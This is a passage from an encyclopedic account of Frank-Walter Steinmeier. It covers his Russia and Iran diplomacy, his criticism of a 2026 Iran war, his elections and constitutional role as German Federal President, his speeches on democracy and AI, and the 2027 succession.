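His critics have a stronger case on Nord Stream 2, a second pair of gas pipelines through the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Gazprom and several European companies agreed to build it in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. The German government called the project commercial, although it would allow Russia to send more gas to Germany without using Ukraine's pipelines. In February 2021, as president, Steinmeier still described energy as almost the last bridge between Russia and Europe, and recalled the more than 20 million Soviet citizens who died in the German war of conquest. Ukraine's ambassador, Andriy Melnyk, protested that millions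 of the dead were Ukrainians.

On 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Steinmeier said that sticking with Nord Stream 2 had clearly been a mistake. He said Germany had held on to bridges that Russia no longer believed in and that Germany's partners had warned about. He admitted that he, like others, had been wrong to think Putin would not accept his country's complete economic, political and moral ruin for the sake of "imperial madness". Steinmeier conceded more than most German politicians of his generation, but he presented the error mainly as a misjudgement of Putin. He described the European order that was to include Russia as a failed project, without calling the aim mistaken.

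Ukraine's government did not forgive him at once. He had planned to travel to Kyiv with the presidents of Poland and the three Baltic states, but said in Warsaw on 12 April that he was apparently not wanted there. Zelensky said that he had received no official request. Chancellor Olaf Scholz then declined to visit Ukraine while it turned away Germany's head of state, and the dispute lasted until Zelensky and Steinmeier spoke by telephone on 5 May. Steinmeier finally visited Ukraine on 25 October. During an air-raid alarm in the northern town of Koriukivka, he spent about an hour and a half in a shelter with residents. In Kyiv he promised Zelensky further military support, although as foreign minister he had repeatedly ruled out sending Ukraine arms.

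### The nuclear agreement with Iran

Steinmeier's other major negotiation as foreign minister, over Iran's nuclear programme, produced an agreement that worked for some years. Making reactor fuel requires enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Western governments suspected that Iran wanted the option of a weapon, which Iran denied.

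In Vienna on 14 July 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and to cut its enriched stock to 300 kilograms. It also agreed to reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years, to disable the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and to admit international inspectors to its nuclear facilities. In return, the United Nations, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions linked to the nuclear programme, which had cut Iran's oil sales and shut its banks out of much of world finance. The American negotiators calculated that Iran would need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. If Iran broke its promises, the other parties could bring back the UN sanctions through a procedure called "snapback".

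Germany was the only country negotiating with Iran that had no permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It had begun the talks with France and Britain in 2003, and its trade with Iran gave its sanctions some weight. Steinmeier took part during both his terms as foreign minister and attended the decisive rounds in Lausanne and Vienna in 2015. But he was one of several people who shaped the final agreement. The interim agreement of November 2013 was reached before he returned to office, and the American and Iranian ministers, John Kerry and Mohammad Javad Zarif, did much of the hardest bargaining. Steinmeier (2015) described the agreement as a promise in a speech to a Munich Security Conference meeting in Tehran that October, on his first visit to Iran.

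President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. European governments could not make up for the lost trade. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Germany, France and Britain triggered the snapback that August. The German foreign minister, Wadephul (2025), told the UN General Assembly that Iran's breaches had left them no choice.

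### The war of 2026

By mid-March 2026, the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for two weeks. Steinmeier first questioned the war's legal basis on 16 March, according to Yeni Şafak's *German leaders blast Iran war as 'dubious,' warn of catastrophic escalation* (2026). Eight days later, at a ceremony for the 75th anniversary of the Foreign Ministry's re-establishment, he said he believed the war broke international law. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and governments that strike first usually claim that an attack was imminent. Steinmeier said there was little doubt that this justification did not hold, according to Hallam's *Germany laments Trump's 'avoidable, unnecessary' Iran war* (2026). He also called the war avoidable and unnecessary if its aim had really been to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

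Drawing on his own experience of Russia, Steinmeier said that relations with the United States would not return to what they were before Trump's second inauguration, just as relations with Russia would not return to what they were before the invasion of Ukraine. According to Rinke and Murray (2026), in *German president calls Iran war a disastrous mistake*, he said Germany should apply what it had learned from its "excessive dependencies" on Russia to American defence and technology. He suggested that a dispute between the Pentagon and the American AI company Anthropic over safety limits could be a wake-up call for Europe.

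Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU had kept Germany out of the war but avoided a legal verdict. Jens Spahn, his party's leader in the Bundestag, said that the legal assessment was the government's responsibility and that he expected office-holders to wait for it and respect it. Jürgen Hardt, the parliamentary group's foreign policy spokesman, made the same objection in *German president says no reason to align with Trump on Iran war*. *Keine Schutzklausel für Steinmeier* (Stemmler 2026), an article hostile to the war in the left-wing daily *Junge Welt*, collects statements from other critics, who addressed the Iranian regime or Steinmeier himself. Alexander Hoffmann of the CSU said that international law must not become a protective clause for terrorist regimes. Josef Schuster, president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, said that anyone who lightly called the war illegal was ignoring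 history, since Iran had pursued Israel's destruction since 1979. The CDU member Ellen Demuth called Steinmeier's own foreign policy record "devastating".

Spahn had a point about responsibility, because the government conducts foreign policy and a president who contradicts it can confuse other countries. But few critics answered the argument about imminence. The government said its legal review was still under way and would consider Iran's violations of international law and a "latent threat" to Israel's existence, as Logan reports in *German president says US-Israeli war on Iran is illegal*. A latent threat is by definition not imminent, so it would not be enough on the usual reading of the Charter. Adis Ahmetović, the SPD group's foreign policy spokesman, said Steinmeier was only repeating what most experts in international law had said since the war began.

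Some of the praise was awkward for Steinmeier. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, praised him for condemning violations against Iranians, and Tino Chrupalla, co-leader of the far-right AfD, said Steinmeier was right for once.

Steinmeier has kept to his judgement of the war. At the Doha Forum on 6 December 2026, he called it costly, dangerous and unwise, according to Gulf Times' *Doha Forum 2026* (2026), while siding with the Gulf states against Iranian attacks on them. He warned that deterrence without dialogue leads to a spiral of mistrust, much as he had told NATO in 2016. He added that dialogue without deterrence invites exploitation, which is close to his critics' longstanding complaint about his Russia policy.

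## Federal President since 2017

Steinmeier stepped down as foreign minister in January 2017 to stand for Federal President. The Federal Convention, rather than the public, elects the president. It exists only for this vote and consists of all members of the Bundestag and an equal number of electors from the sixteen states. Each state parliament chooses its electors in proportion to the strength of its parties. The electors need not be politicians, and in 2022 the virologist Christian Drosten was one of them. The members vote in secret and without debate. A candidate needs a majority of all members to win on the first or second ballot, but only the most votes on the third.

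The Basic Law limits the presidency in response to the experience of the Weimar Republic. Weimar voters elected the president directly, he could govern by emergency decree, and in January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. The Federal President is not directly elected and has far fewer powers.

### The votes of 2017 and 2022

When Joachim Gauck announced in June 2016 that he would not stand again, no party could choose his successor alone. The CDU/CSU had 539 of the 1,260 members of the coming Federal Convention. The SPD, the Greens and the Left Party together had 626, five short of a majority. Merkel wanted to nominate Marianne Birthler, a Green who had run the archive of the East German secret police, but Birthler declined. Sigmar Gabriel, the SPD chairman, had meanwhile publicly proposed Steinmeier, and Merkel had no strong candidate to run against him. On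 14 November the CDU/CSU endorsed Steinmeier, whom Merkel had defeated in the 2009 federal election.

The Greens and the FDP also backed him, and on 12 February 2017 he won 931 votes in the first ballot. The Left Party's candidate, Christoph Butterwegge, a political scientist and critic of Hartz IV, came second with 128.

Steinmeier announced in May 2021 that he wanted a second term. This was a gamble, because a federal election was four months away and the SPD was polling at about 15 per cent. The SPD won that election and formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. The three parties held 778 of the 1,472 seats in the next Federal Convention, so the CDU/CSU could not have stopped him. The CDU/CSU announced its support in January 2022, a day after the Greens. On 13 February he received 1,045 votes, winning again in the first ballot, and became the first Social Democrat to win a second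 term. The AfD nominated Max Otte, a CDU member whose party suspended him for accepting and later expelled him.

The usual percentages for the two elections, 74 and 78, suggest that his support grew. But the first is a share of all members or of all ballots, and the second leaves out abstentions and invalid votes. On any common basis his share fell:

| Steinmeier's votes as a share of | 2017 | 2022 |
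|---|---|---|
| all members of the Convention | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| all ballots cast | 74.3% | 72.7% |
| votes for a named candidate | 82.0% | 78.0% |

The AfD's growth from 35 to 152 members of the Federal Convention explains much of the decline in Steinmeier's share of the vote between 2017 and 2022. Defections do not explain it, since the number of members from the parties backing him who did not vote for him barely changed, from at least 176 of 1,107 to at least 180 of 1,225.

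### Signing laws and choosing chancellors

Most of the president's formal acts take effect only when the chancellor or a minister countersigns them, so he cannot pursue his own policies. He appoints federal judges and officers and can pardon people in a limited range of federal cases.

Federal laws need the president's signature. By custom, a president refuses to sign only if he seriously doubts that a law is constitutional, which has happened nine times since 1949. Steinmeier withheld his signature once, in 2020, from a bill against right-wing extremism and hate crime. It required social networks to report certain posts, such as death threats, to the Federal Criminal Police Office, along with data identifying the user. A month after the Bundestag passed the bill, the Federal Constitutional Court published a ruling that existing rules on handing over customer data were too broad, and the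 bill relied on similar rules. Because Steinmeier supported the bill's aim, he asked for a correction instead of rejecting it outright. Parliament amended the rules, and he signed in spring 2021.

He also proposes a chancellor to the Bundestag. This is usually a formality because the parties have normally agreed on a majority beforehand, but in May 2025 Steinmeier's nominee, Friedrich Merz, fell six votes short in the first ballot. He was the first prospective chancellor to fail at that stage, and he won the second ballot that afternoon.

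The president can dissolve the Bundestag only if it has failed to elect a chancellor with a majority of its members, or if a chancellor has lost a confidence vote and asks for a dissolution. The first situation gave Steinmeier his influence in 2017, although he never had to use this power, and the second arose in 2024.

### The winter of 2017–18

In the election of 24 September 2017 the SPD fell to 20.5 per cent, its worst result in any federal election before 2025. Its leader, Martin Schulz, announced that evening that the party would go into opposition. Merkel negotiated with the FDP and the Greens instead, but the FDP walked out shortly before midnight on 19 November. The next day the SPD leadership again ruled out a grand coalition, and Merkel said she would prefer a new election to leading a minority government.

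Neither of them could call one. The Bundestag has no right to dissolve itself. A chancellor can open the way by losing a confidence vote, but Merkel's term had ended when the new Bundestag first met in October. She was staying on as caretaker at Steinmeier's request, and constitutional lawyers generally hold that a caretaker cannot ask for such a vote. The only remaining route was Article 63 of the Basic Law:

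1. The president proposes a chancellor, with no fixed deadline. The candidate needs a majority of all members, which in 2017 meant 355 of 709.
2. If the candidate fails, the Bundestag has 14 days to elect someone else by the same majority.
3. If it does not, it votes again, and whoever gets the most votes wins.
4. If the winner has a majority of all members, the president must make the appointment. Otherwise he has seven days to appoint the winner as head of a minority government or dissolve the Bundestag.

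Steinmeier therefore controlled when the procedure began and, if no majority emerged, how it ended. He could wait while talks between the parties still seemed possible. A party hoping for an election also had to consider that he might appoint Merkel without a majority.

On 20 November Steinmeier told the parties publicly that they had asked voters for responsibility and could not hand it back when governing became difficult. He met their leaders separately over the following days and on 30 November brought Merkel, Schulz and the CSU leader, Horst Seehofer, together at Bellevue Palace, his official residence. By then the SPD had agreed to talk. In January 2018 an SPD conference approved formal negotiations by 362 votes to 279, and in a postal ballot 66 per cent of the members who voted accepted the resulting coalition agreement. The Bundestag elected Merkel on 14 March with 364 votes, nine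 more than she needed. Forming the government had taken 171 days, longer than ever before in the Federal Republic.

Steinmeier deserves only part of the credit for the SPD's change of course. He could not order the party into a coalition, and it had its own reasons to reconsider. The polls gave it little hope of gaining from another election, and many of its members of parliament had only just won their seats. But Steinmeier ruled out a quick new election and gave Schulz a respectable reason to reverse himself, since refusing to talk would have meant turning down the head of state, who came from Schulz's own party.

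The outcome had drawbacks, since the SPD's place in government left the AfD as the largest opposition party, and Germany did not try a minority government, which is common in Scandinavia. Steinmeier could reasonably answer that the talks failed only eight weeks after the election, and that holding another one before the parties had tried every majority would have treated the first result as a mistake.

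### The dissolution of 2024

On 6 November 2024 Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, and lost his majority. Unlike Merkel, who was a caretaker chancellor in late 2017, Scholz could ask for a confidence vote. He meant to lose it, as Schröder had in 2005. On 16 December he received 207 of the 367 votes he needed, with 394 members voting against him and 116 abstaining.

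Steinmeier then had 21 days to decide whether to dissolve the Bundestag, and he was free to refuse. He spoke to the leaders of the parties in the Bundestag, concluded that no other government could find a majority, and dissolved parliament on 27 December. The larger parties had already agreed to hold the election on 23 February 2025. The Basic Law requires an election within sixty days of a dissolution, so dissolving parliament before 25 December would have ruled out that date.

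He had much less influence than in 2017 because hardly anyone was left to persuade. His test was again whether the existing Bundestag could still produce a government. In his address that day, he also warned against foreign interference in the campaign and singled out the platform X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed the AfD a week earlier.

### How openly a president should speak

The president's speeches need no countersignature, and the law gives him wide freedom in what he says. In 2013 Gauck used a word meaning "nutcases" for supporters of the NPD, a far-right party, and the party sued. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that a president breaches the parties' right to equal treatment only if he plainly neglects his duty to bring people together and takes sides arbitrarily. The court holds chancellors to a stricter standard, and in 2022 it found that Merkel had violated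 the AfD's rights with a remark made on an official trip.

The restraint Germans expect of a president is therefore mostly custom. In Steinmeier's first term, critics thought he was too restrained. They found his speeches careful and worthy but hard to remember, and wished for something like Roman Herzog's 1997 demand that a "jolt" go through Germany.

The criticism has some basis, but Steinmeier has also been blunt or taken risks at times. After far-right riots in Chemnitz in 2018, his Facebook page promoted a concert against racism. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then general secretary of the CDU, objected because one of the bands had a history of violent lyrics against the police. In January 2020, at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he said he wished he could say Germans had learned from history once and for all, but could not while hatred was spreading.

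A president also has practical reasons for restraint. One who regularly attacks parties will find it harder to mediate between them, and in November 2017 Steinmeier needed every leader from the CSU to the Greens to accept his invitation. He was not elected on a programme, either. When he proposed in June 2022 that young people do a compulsory period of social service, ministers from the Greens and the FDP rejected the idea at once, and he had no means of pursuing it. His verdict on the Iran war in 2026 also drew the objection that he was intruding on the government's work.

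The argument for presidential neutrality is weaker when a party threatens the constitutional order, because the president swears to defend the Basic Law. Steinmeier drew this distinction on the day of his re-election, when he said that his office stood above the parties but that he was not neutral about democracy and would oppose anyone who attacked it.

He went furthest in his speech at Bellevue on 9 November 2025. Germans associate the date with the proclamation of the republic in 1918, the pogrom against Jews in 1938 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, and Steinmeier (2025) called it deeply ambivalent. According to *Plea for a robust democracy* (2025), a report based on the news agency dpa, he said that democracy and freedom had never been "so under attack" in reunified Germany. He named Russian aggression and the far right among the threats. He also ruled out political cooperation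 with those who attack the constitution, as LaPresse (2025) reported, and said that an aggressively anti-constitutional party must always reckon with a ban. He did not name the AfD, but the party reacted angrily.

In an interview with *Die Zeit*, he defended the "firewall", the other parties' refusal to work with the AfD. According to osna.fm's *Steinmeier Urges 'Brand Walls' and Social‑Media Bans to Guard Democracy from Extremists*, he said that attempts to tame extremists by giving them power had failed, and not only in the Weimar Republic. He wanted the state to show its legal instruments against enemies of democracy and use them where necessary. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government, and not the president, can ask the Constitutional Court to ban the AfD.

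The AfD's share of the vote rose from 12.6 per cent in 2017 to 20.8 per cent in 2025, so Steinmeier's years of caution did not hold the party back. Sharper speeches might not have done so either. Many AfD voters already distrust the established parties, and a president whom those parties chose may only confirm that distrust when he condemns the AfD.

His immigration speech of 25 August 2026 took more account of such voters. He defended immigration, warned against defining the nation by descent and said there were no first- or second-class citizens, but he also urged politicians to take concerns about immigration seriously. According to n-tv's report (2026), he counted as German everyone who lives in the country lawfully and helps to shape it. That is too broad in law, since millions of lawful residents have only a foreign passport. It is also hard to reconcile, as a view of who belongs, with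 the case of Murat Kurnaz, who was born and raised in Bremen but whom Steinmeier's Chancellery had helped to keep out of Germany in 2002. On 3 October 2026, the anniversary of reunification, Steinmeier spoke about how a democracy can assert itself.

### Artificial intelligence and digital platforms

Steinmeier has no executive power over AI policy. The government, the Bundestag and the EU make the rules, and an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies in Germany without his signature. He can only try to influence the debate, as he did in July 2024 in a speech at Bellevue, *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* ("The digital public sphere") (Steinmeier, 2024). He argued that citizens who supply data to technologies and business models they do not properly understand lose some of the independent judgement that the Enlightenment stood for. He called for media education and a mark of origin for information.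 He also raised the old idea of a European public-service platform as an alternative to American and Chinese ones, but left open whether it was realistic.

In June 2026 the press reported that Mario Voigt, Minister-President of Thuringia, and Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, had used AI to draft speeches and articles. Steinmeier's office responded that politicians should never delegate their judgement to automated text generation, according to osna.fm's *German President Warns Against Political Misuse of AI*. His staff may use AI for research but not to write any part of a speech. Since they draft his speeches, the objection must be that someone has to think the text through, not that a politician has to write every word himself. A politician who thoroughly reworked an AI draft could also claim to have done that.

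In early November, Steinmeier called AI the "technology question of the 21st century" and warned of its consequences for democratic societies, according to *Steinmeier nennt KI Technologiefrage des 21. Jahrhunderts* (2026). He said Europe had to catch up with the United States and China if it wanted a say in regulating AI (dpa-AFX, 2026). He had been more confident about rules in 2024, when he praised the AI Act and expected that Europe could set standards for the world.

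### The succession

The Basic Law does not allow a third consecutive term. On 10 November 2026 Merz presented Ilse Aigner, president of the Bavarian state parliament and a former federal agriculture minister, as the CDU leadership's nominee. She said she wanted to represent the "strong political centre" and help overcome divisions, according to *Ilse Aigner nominated for Federal President* (2026), another dpa report. She would be the first woman and the first CSU politician to serve as Federal President.

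The Federal Convention will elect the next Federal President on 30 January 2027. It will again have 1,260 members, so a candidate needs 631 votes to win in either of the first two ballots. The news agency dpa expects Aigner to win. Steinmeier's term ends on 18 March.
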